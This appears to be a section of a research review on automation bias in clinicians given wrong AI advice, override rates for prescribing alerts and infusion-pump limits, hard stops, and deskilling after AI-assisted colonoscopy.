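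Waiting for rare harms to occur in a trial is slow and, for lethal ones, unethical. Simulation partly avoids this problem because researchers can make the rare event common. They could give clinicians and a controller several hundred simulated cases in which the computed setting lies beyond the limit, some because the patient needs more treatment and others because a sensor has failed. Counting how often each side is right would provide real numbers for the first row of the walking table. To apply the result to a hospital, researchers would also need to know how common each kind of case is there, which device logs could help establish.

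## Experiments on clinicians given wrong machine advice

The value of a clinician's veto depends on how many of the machine's errors she catches. Researchers can measure this by giving clinicians wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when the software gives no warning, despite evidence to the contrary. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) attributes two kinds of error to it: errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice although she has information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the software did not prompt her. In the invented walking session, the therapist would commit the first error if she approved a recommended 30% just after seeing the patient's knee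 wobble, and the second if she overlooked the wobble because the screen showed no warning.

### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

One explanation is that people check less when a machine has given them an answer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other evidence or think through all the evidence they have.

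Checking less is partly a sensible response to a reliable machine. If its advice is right 99 times out of 100 and each check takes five minutes, a clinician who checks every recommendation spends more than eight hours for each error she could find. She may reasonably give that time to other patients, but then she will probably miss the error.

Workload may matter for a similar reason. In a 2010 review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance to how people divide limited attention. On this view, a nurse with several patients would pay the least attention to the patient whose machine seemed to be working well.

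The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people more likely to follow wrong machine advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that about 7% of the time, AI advice led participants to make errors they would probably not have made alone. Time pressure did not raise that figure, though there may have been too few such errors to detect a change. However, time pressure did make participants move their answers further towards the AI's.

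Earlier correct advice may also build trust. For this reason, the mammography and intensive-care experiments described below began with correct or safe advice. Neither had a comparison group that started without it, so they cannot show how much it mattered.

Some of the effect may occur whether the advice comes from a machine or a person. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels.

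### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Sánchez thinks a 2023 experiment gives the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each image, the radiologists saw a BI-RADS category suggested by what they believed was a new AI system. The suggestion was right for all of the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

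| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The veto calculation in the previous section assumed a clinician who catches 60% of the machine's errors, which is better than any of these groups did. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily led to rate a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, which in practice would mean unnecessary tests for healthy women.

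The table does not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If inexperienced radiologists would rate 60% of mammograms correctly on their own, for example, then right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points, to 80%, and wrong ones lowered it by 40 points, to 20%.

Dratsch and colleagues also made up the suggestions instead of using a real AI, and 30% of those for the last 40 images were wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong. It is hard to know whether the study understates or overstates how readily radiologists follow wrong advice in practice. The frequent errors may have made some radiologists more cautious, in which case they would follow a wrong suggestion from a more reliable system even more readily. But no patient's care depended on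 these readings, and radiologists may be more careful when it does.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that wrong AI advice doesn't affect experts.

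Clinicians also accept wrong machine readings in patient care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### Cancers the software missed

Unlike a wrong mark on an image, a missing mark gives the clinician nothing to inspect. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied such omissions with a commercial system. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again with the software six weeks later. The researchers chose the cases to include 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 cancer-free mammograms that it marked.

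Among the 14 cancers the software missed, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

False marks did not mislead these readers the way they had misled the inexperienced readers of brain scans. With the software, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 mammograms without cancer, compared with 21% unaided. Low scores on the software's marks may have reassured them. In one normal mammogram described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on their own, but only two did so with the software, which gave its own marks scores of 35% or less.

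The software marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100. A lower threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked but produce more marks, and readers already spent longer on mammograms with four or more marks (34 seconds) than on those with none (25 seconds).

Eye-tracking showed that readers' eyes paused slightly less often on the missed-cancer cases when they had the software (0.44 pauses a second, compared with 0.47 without it). This drop was small compared with the fall in sensitivity. Perhaps readers often looked at the right place but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

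Such misses are much rarer in ordinary screening than in this set of cases, and software that causes some of them can still help overall. Sánchez describes MASAI, a randomized trial with 105,934 Swedish women, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI.

Omission errors still weaken the argument for human supervision. When software fails to mark a cancer, it can lead the clinician to miss it too, and clinicians cannot use a veto to correct errors they share with the software.

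### Flawed advice from language models

Language models give their advice in fluent prose, which may make wrong answers more convincing, although the studies that Sánchez reviewed did not test this directly. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomized trial of flawed advice in which 44 physicians in Pakistan took part. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

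*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

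These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The loss occurred even though consulting the model was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants did so.

Like the mammography experiment, this one compared good advice with bad and had no group working unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Wrong advice reduced accuracy below that baseline, while right advice made an accurate decision far more likely.

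*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how well physicians distinguish correct machine advice from wrong advice. It compared 736 answers that physicians gave with and without a language model. Physicians adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, but gave up their own correct answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong. Overall, the model improved their accuracy.

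A clinician's confidence may not show which decisions need a second look. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40% when it was wrong. They tended to be more confident with the software on, but their confidence did not track whether the software was right.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

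These experiments concern diagnosis, which doesn't affect the patient until somebody acts on it. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) came closer to the question of safety limits in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* by asking doctors whether they would stop a machine from giving a dose.

Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room had a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for the next hour, then saw a recommendation on a screen and could revise the prescription. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically.

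The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two involved extreme overdosing or underdosing. One of those two sharply increased the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. In a pilot described in a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' safe and unsafe labels.

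| | Unsafe recommendations | Safe recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Number shown | 76 | 152 |
| Doctor would stop the machine | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor would stop it or ask for a senior opinion | 92% | Not reported |

About six of the 76 unsafe recommendations would therefore have gone ahead without anyone stopping them or asking for help. The doctors did much better than the radiologists, but under more favourable conditions. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the share that doctors stopped. The doctors were under no time pressure and had only one patient at a time. They had committed to a dose before seeing the machine's, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system on patients in real time.

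After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors gave in and let the dose go ahead. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%), which would protect patients only if a senior doctor were available.

The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. They seem to have recognised a strange dose without investigating what had gone wrong. Such recognition is enough to stop an extreme dose, but probably not an ordinary-looking dose that is wrong for the patient.

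Doctors would also have to keep stopping the machine's recommendations at this rate in daily work. If 10 in every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop about 8 of those 10 and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation may do no harm if the doctor's own dose is equally good. But after hundreds of unnecessary stops, doctors would probably begin to let more recommendations through, including unsafe ones.

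### Explanations, confidence displays and other remedies

The most direct evidence for a remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of a confidence display. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

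The trial does not show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light caused the difference. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than errors that language models make on their own. If all three models make the same mistake about a drug, the light will be green and the physician will get no warning.

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong machine advice. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports a simulation with six radiologists and 200 mammograms. In deliberately misleading cases, automation bias occurred 36% of the time without explanations and about 17% of the time when the software highlighted the areas behind its assessment. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice.

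These results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. A radiologist can inspect a highlighted area in seconds, but checking a written argument for a diagnosis can take nearly as much work as making the diagnosis.

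Citations may do harm if readers treat them as proof. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians adopted correct advice more often when it came with a supporting citation (77% versus 34%), but they resisted wrong advice less often when it had one (35% versus 92%). The wrong answers with citations may also have been more plausible even without them, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

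*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. The effect on clinicians is less clear. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), described earlier, clinicians who gave their own assessment first were slightly less accurate on average than those who saw the AI's first. These averages combine good and bad advice, so clinicians who went first may still have resisted more of the bad advice. In Festor's simulation, every doctor recorded a dose before seeing the recommendation, and they still changed it afterward in 46% of cases.

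Training did not prevent the errors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Sánchez points out that the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, because every physician in it had taken the training course.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that, in a laboratory task, warnings reduced a biased AI's influence on people classifying tissue samples for invented syndromes. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. A general warning does not tell a clinician which recommendation to doubt, which may be why the case-by-case traffic light looks more promising.

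### Approval at the bedside and limits set beforehand

Sánchez notes that a clinician can satisfy a human-in-the-loop rule by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. The experiments show that clinicians let some dangerous recommendations through even when they do examine them. Clinician approval is therefore a weak safeguard on its own.

A limit set beforehand works even when the doctor is exhausted or in another room. A dose ceiling can block extreme overdoses like those in Festor's simulation. But if the ceiling is 10 units and a patient can tolerate only 5, the ceiling won't block a computed dose of 8, so somebody still has to notice the error.

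People can identify some dangers before a system is in use. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) assessed the safety of the AI Clinician, which recommends sepsis treatment. As part of that assessment, they defined four hazards in sepsis treatment. A hospital could set limits to guard against such hazards.

None of the experiments described here directly compares a supervising clinician with a preset limit. The intensive-care simulation comes closest, but all its doctors judged each recommendation as it appeared, and no group had a preset limit. Adding such a group would show how many unsafe doses each safeguard stops and how many useful doses it blocks.

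Automation bias also affects the earlier compromise, in which the controller displays its estimate and the therapist decides whether to lower her floor. In the invented example of 1,000 walking sessions, 20 of the controller's 30 reductions below the floor were useful and 10 came from a slipped sensor. The table below uses acceptance rates from the experiments. If a radiologist was given a wrong suggestion and gave a wrong rating, it counts as accepting the suggestion.

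| Arrangement | Useful reductions | Mistaken reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Controller goes below the floor by itself | 20 | 10 |
| Controller asks, and the therapist responds like the intensive-care doctors | 14 | 2 |
| Controller asks, and the therapist responds like the inexperienced radiologists | 16 | 8 |
| Floor stays fixed | 0 | 0 |

These rates come from very different tasks, so they only illustrate the range of possible results. A therapist who responded like the intensive-care doctors would prevent most of the mistakes and keep most of the benefit. One who responded like the inexperienced radiologists would approve about four requests in five, whether or not the sensor had slipped. The patient would then get two useful reductions for every mistaken one, the same ratio as with a controller that needed no approval.

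A therapist is more likely to catch the slipped sensor if the screen shows the raw signal as well as the recommended 30%. Lowering the walking floor is rarely urgent, so she could review requests to lower it after the session, when she has time to check the sensor and is no longer watching the patient's feet.

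## Alerts and pumps that block a clinician's order

Hospitals have long used preset limits to catch staff mistakes. In the invented walking session, one such limit, the hospital's hard minimum of 25%, stopped the therapist from entering 20%. Real hospitals have these limits in their prescribing software and infusion pumps, and researchers have studied them in millions of orders and infusions.

### How software questions or refuses an order

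When a doctor enters a prescription on a computer, the software compares it with the patient's record, including other drugs, allergies and kidney function. If the order breaks a rule, an alert appears. A soft stop lets the doctor continue after acknowledging the alert, often by giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes some hard stops that the user can pass, but only after a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist or a specialist.

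An infusion pump checks the dose later, when a nurse programs it at the bedside. It compares the dose with its drug library, the hospital's list of drugs with their standard concentrations and dose limits. Suppose the library gives a sedative a soft maximum of 4 units per kilogram per hour and a hard maximum of 8. If the nurse enters 5, the pump shows a warning that she can dismiss. If she means to enter 3 and types 30, the pump does not accept the dose. But if the doctor ordered 1.5 and she enters 3, no alert appears, because 3 is a normal dose for other patients.

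A nurse can also bypass a pump's hard limit by not using the drug library. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) explains that a hard limit forces the nurse either to reprogram the infusion or to stop using the safety software. In "basic mode", the nurse enters everything by hand and the dose limits no longer apply.

### How often clinicians dismiss soft stops

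Clinicians dismiss most soft stops. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of prescribing alerts. Pharmacists, physicians or other reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The table gives the lowest and highest figures for three common types of alert.

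| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |

The share of overrides that reviewers approved varied widely between studies. For alerts about kidney function, it was 12% in one study and 87.5% in another. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, so the variation probably comes from differences between the hospitals' alerts and between the studies' criteria. The most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding were that the patient had tolerated the drug before or that they would monitor the patient, but a plan to monitor makes an override safe only if somebody carries it out.

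A more recent preprint, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed's *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (2025), reports an average override rate of 80% for drug-interaction alerts. The share of inappropriate overrides again varied widely, from 3% to over 90%.

Doctors are right to dismiss many alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts about 20 drugs and found only 28 (7%) clinically relevant. If all 382 had been hard stops, they would have blocked about 13 orders without good reason for every one that warranted an alert. However, the researchers chose these drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the drugs are not typical.

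Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that a high override rate alone cannot establish alert fatigue. Fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many irrelevant alerts start to ignore important ones too, is often blamed for high rates. If it were the cause, clinicians would dismiss all types of alert at similar rates. In one study the paper cites, the rates differed considerably, and drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides overall. Clinicians may therefore have underestimated those particular dangers, or the dangers may have been poorly explained in the alerts. Only 3 of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported how many overrides were inappropriate, which a hospital would need to know before making an alert harder to dismiss.

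### The trial of a nearly hard stop

In a randomized trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested a harder alert at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, Strom considers this one of the very few drug interactions that research has shown to matter, so it was a good candidate for a block.

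The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to the new alert or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered both drugs. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes how the new alert worked. If a clinician ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together, a window stated that the system could not process the order. The clinician then had two ways to get the drug:

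- record that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems;
- bypass the ordering system by phoning the pharmacist.

Strom and colleagues counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, 111 of 194 alerts succeeded with the nearly hard stop (57%), compared with 20 of 148 with usual practice (14%). At the usual-practice rate, only about 26 of the 194 would have succeeded, so the block prevented roughly 85 additional reorders.

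It also delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days, International Business Times reports in *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. Penn Medicine says none of the four patients came to harm.

That is about one known delay for every 21 reorders prevented. It is hard to say whether preventing the reorders justified the delays, because the trial measured what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled. An alert would also count as successful if the clinician reordered the drug after eleven minutes or gave up on a drug the patient needed.

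The ethics board had first objected to the trial because it thought the alert so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group might be unethical. It let the study proceed only if someone monitored patients for harm. A hospital that had switched the alert on without such monitoring might have seen the fall in dangerous orders and missed the delays.

### Hard stops in other hospitals

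The Philadelphia alert was only one design. In 2018, Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles on hard stops, and TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises their findings. Hard stops improved process measures, which record what clinicians do, in roughly 80–90% of the studies that assessed them, and improved outcomes in a similar share. Some studies found fewer blood clots in injured patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs or fewer unnecessary scans for back pain. However, only half of the studies that focused on patients' health found an improvement.

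Four studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones, and hard stops performed better in three. In one of these three, hard stops saved more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. In the fourth study, of reminders to renew physical restraint orders, the soft stop worked as well as the hard one. No study compared how often patients came to harm under the two kinds of alert.

Some clinicians found ways around the blocks. At one hospital, a note template required doctors to state the purpose of chemotherapy before they could continue. Doctors avoided the template, and documentation did not increase. In another study, researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Physicians who had to complete a pain assessment often chose the quickest route through it, even when this produced contradictory records. False entries are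 worse than dismissed alerts because the next clinician may rely on them.

Users were more accepting where hospitals involved them in the design, responded quickly to complaints or kept blocks rare. Some of the successes came from hospitals that worked hard at implementation, so a hospital that installed the same alert without that effort could do worse.

Newer reviews mostly cover alerts in general and differ on how much patients benefit. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) covers 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. Most of the studies that measured patients' outcomes also reported a benefit. But one alert, meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics around heart surgery, preceded a rise in wound infections, which suggests that following an alert can harm patients.

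*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter standard, and only eight studies met it, seven of them randomized. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians changed a prescription, but did not significantly reduce harmful drug interactions. The result is compatible with odds of such harm from 44% lower to 34% higher, so the alerts could still usefully reduce it.

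### Dose limits in infusion pumps

Nurses dismiss pump warnings even more often than doctors dismiss prescribing alerts. Souza and colleagues analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Users overrode 93% of the soft-limit alerts and 98% of the alerts for a large change in rate. The researchers, who work for the pump manufacturer Baxter, had no patient records, so they could not tell how many of these overrides were appropriate.

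The researchers also counted "good catches", meaning alerts after which the user changed the infusion. Hard limits accounted for 68% of them, but this overstates how many errors the limits stopped, because the researchers counted every attempt to pass a hard limit as a good catch, even if the user had made no mistake.

In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019) examined what hard limits blocked over three years in one intensive care unit for newborns. The pumps stopped 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, about one for every 2,300 infusions nurses started. One programmed dose was 29 times the maximum, and some doses of high-risk drugs such as morphine, fentanyl and insulin were 5 to 24 times the maximum.

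The researchers reviewed 20 of the 160 cases and classified 15 as true discrepancies. In the other five, the nurse may have been priming the pump (running it at a high rate to prepare it for use). Priming took 15 to 30 minutes at two to four times the normal dose setting, instead of an hour, and nurses said they needed the speed for urgent cases. Even a limit on extreme doses therefore had a legitimate exception that its designers had not provided for.

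Soft-maximum alerts in the same unit led nurses to reprogram or cancel 2,093 infusions, but nurses overrode 79% of the alerts. Many of the doses were only 20–50% above the soft maximum and far below the hard one. In one month, a single baby accounted for three-quarters of the alerts, including all 415 for the painkiller hydromorphone. A hard limit at the same dose might have repeatedly blocked pain relief that the baby needed.

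The dose limits in a pump's library do not help if the nurse selects the wrong patient or drug. Entering the wrong weight can make a large overdose look normal per kilogram. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* found that only 21 of 601 medication errors reported in another newborn unit involved a wrong infusion rate, although reported errors may not represent all errors.

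Nurses can also bypass the limits altogether. In Melton's unit they used basic mode for 13% of infusion starts, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids they gave. In a 2016 study that the Joint Commission cites in *Sentinel Event Alert 63*, bypassing the pump or its library accounted for about a tenth of infusion errors and policy violations. AHRQ PSNet's *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (2024) describes a children's hospital where staff used the safety software for only 46% of infusions. Updating the library there raised use more than any other measure did, and it also reduced alerts the most.

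### When a block does more good than harm

These studies suggest that blocking works best when a rule has few legitimate exceptions and clinicians can appeal quickly. A version of the earlier break-even calculation shows why both conditions matter. Let *q* be the share of blocked orders that were in fact right for the patient, *H* the average harm from letting a wrong order through, and *D* the average harm from blocking a right one. Compared with having no alert, the block does more good than harm if

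(1 − *q*) × *H* > *q* × *D*.

If one in 20 blocked orders was correct, the block is worthwhile as long as a wrongful block does less than 19 times the harm of a wrong order. If half were correct, a wrongful block must do less harm than a wrong order. A fast appeal reduces the harm of a wrongful block because the patient waits minutes instead of days. A soft stop would already prevent some of the wrong orders, which makes the case for a hard stop weaker than under this formula.

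The newborn unit fits the claim fairly well. If all five doubtful cases were priming, *q* was about a quarter, and a wrongful block would have to do three times the harm of an overdose for the limit to be a mistake. Slower priming would rarely do that much harm, though it could in an emergency.

The Philadelphia trial is a harder test because the interaction was dangerous but the rule had real exceptions. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs after the trial, sometimes for a good reason such as HIV. Clinicians could appeal the alert, but its designers had deliberately made this inconvenient so that they would not do it lightly. Four patients still went without treatment, so having an appeal is not enough. It is unclear whether their doctors tried to phone the pharmacist or gave up when the alert appeared.

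Other cases show that the claim is incomplete. The restraint reminders did not need a hard stop, because a soft one worked just as well. The chemotherapy template failed because doctors could avoid it. A faster appeal would not have changed that, so a block also has to cover the route clinicians actually use.

None of these studies compared the same block with a fast and a slow appeal, so this condition remains an inference. Designers could test options such as a pharmacist's call or a password. At the Philadelphia hospitals, ordering both drugs now leads to a call from a pharmacist. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan made physicians enter a password to override some interaction alerts, as Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) describe in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. A password takes only seconds, but a pharmacist may know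 something the doctor has missed. Hospitals could also record how appeals end. If pharmacists approve most of them, the rule is probably too broad.

### Why forbidding an order differs from setting a treatment

Evidence for blocking orders does not apply to a learned controller that exceeds a clinician's limit. A hard stop restricts what a clinician may do, but she or a colleague still chooses the treatment, and any appeal takes place before the patient gets the drug. The controller chooses and delivers the treatment itself, so the drug may already be in the patient's body by the time anyone objects.

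Staff can also inspect a fixed rule more easily than a learned controller. A pump's hard maximum is a number in a list, and a pharmacist who thinks it is wrong can have it changed. In Melton's unit, a team reviewed the library every month and updated it four or five times a year. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes testing a set of limits before use with 226 simulated cases, including infusions at 2, 5 and 10 times the intended rate. This was feasible because the pump's response depended on only a few entries. A learned controller may respond to hours of readings from several sensors, and testers could try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

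The pump studies support setting a fixed maximum dose on a controller more than they support removing one. A nurse's extra zero or a controller's faulty sensor can result in an order for ten times the right dose, and the same maximum can stop either error.

A hospital could also use a learned model to decide which orders to block. People would still choose the treatment, but they could no longer read the rule for blocking orders in advance. Doctors would find it harder to tell whether a block was a mistake, so it would be even more important that they could appeal quickly to someone able to examine the patient.

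## Whether clinicians lose skill after automation arrives

A doctor who appeals against a block needs to reach someone who can judge the case without the software. Such people may become harder to find if clinicians stop practising the tasks that machines now do.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with distinguishing three risks. Deskilling means a clinician loses a skill she already had. Never-skilling means she fails to develop a skill because AI did the work she would have learned it from. Mis-skilling means she picks up faulty habits from the AI's mistakes.

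In the invented walking session, a therapist who set the assistance by hand for ten years might gradually lose her ability to judge how much help a patient needs. A new graduate who has always worked with the controller might never develop that ability. A colleague who learned from a controller with a faulty sensor might come to think that too little support is normal. Long experience protects clinicians only partly, because an expert may know little about a particular rare condition.

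Lost skill matters for override because a clinician needs to know the task to set a sensible limit, notice a bad action or take over when the machine stops. In the earlier veto example, a clinician who caught 60% of the machine's errors raised accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. If lack of practice meant she caught only 40%, accuracy would be 89.5%, slightly worse than the machine alone. That would seem to strengthen the case for letting the machine overrule her, but doing so would leave her with even less practice.

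### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist inspects the lining of the large bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy or die of it. Detection software marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

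Four Polish centres introduced such software in November and December 2021 as part of a randomized trial. From then on it switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The comparison excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

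| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (11% to 47%). The rate fell at all four centres.

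If the software caused this fall, earlier trials may have overestimated its benefits. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. But endoscopists in the comparison groups may also have become worse at working unaided because they used AI for other patients. In the Polish centres, endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had AI. After it arrived, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, which was still below the original rate.

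### Other explanations for the fall

The study was observational, and other things changed besides the introduction of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The analysis included 795 colonoscopies from before the introduction of AI and 1,382 from after it. Busier endoscopists may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. Faster inspection seems the most serious rival explanation, partly because it would also account for the low detection rate on days with AI.

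The patients differed too. Those in the later group were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The adjustment covers sex, but it covers age only by dividing patients into under and over 60. The reasons for the colonoscopy also differed somewhat, and the researchers did not know them for more than a third of patients.

Much of the fall came from the five women among the 19 endoscopists, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men dropped only from 25.2% to 22.4%. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest before AI, which might have happened without AI if those earlier results had been unusually good. Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility and warn that each endoscopist did too few colonoscopies to be assessed reliably as an individual.

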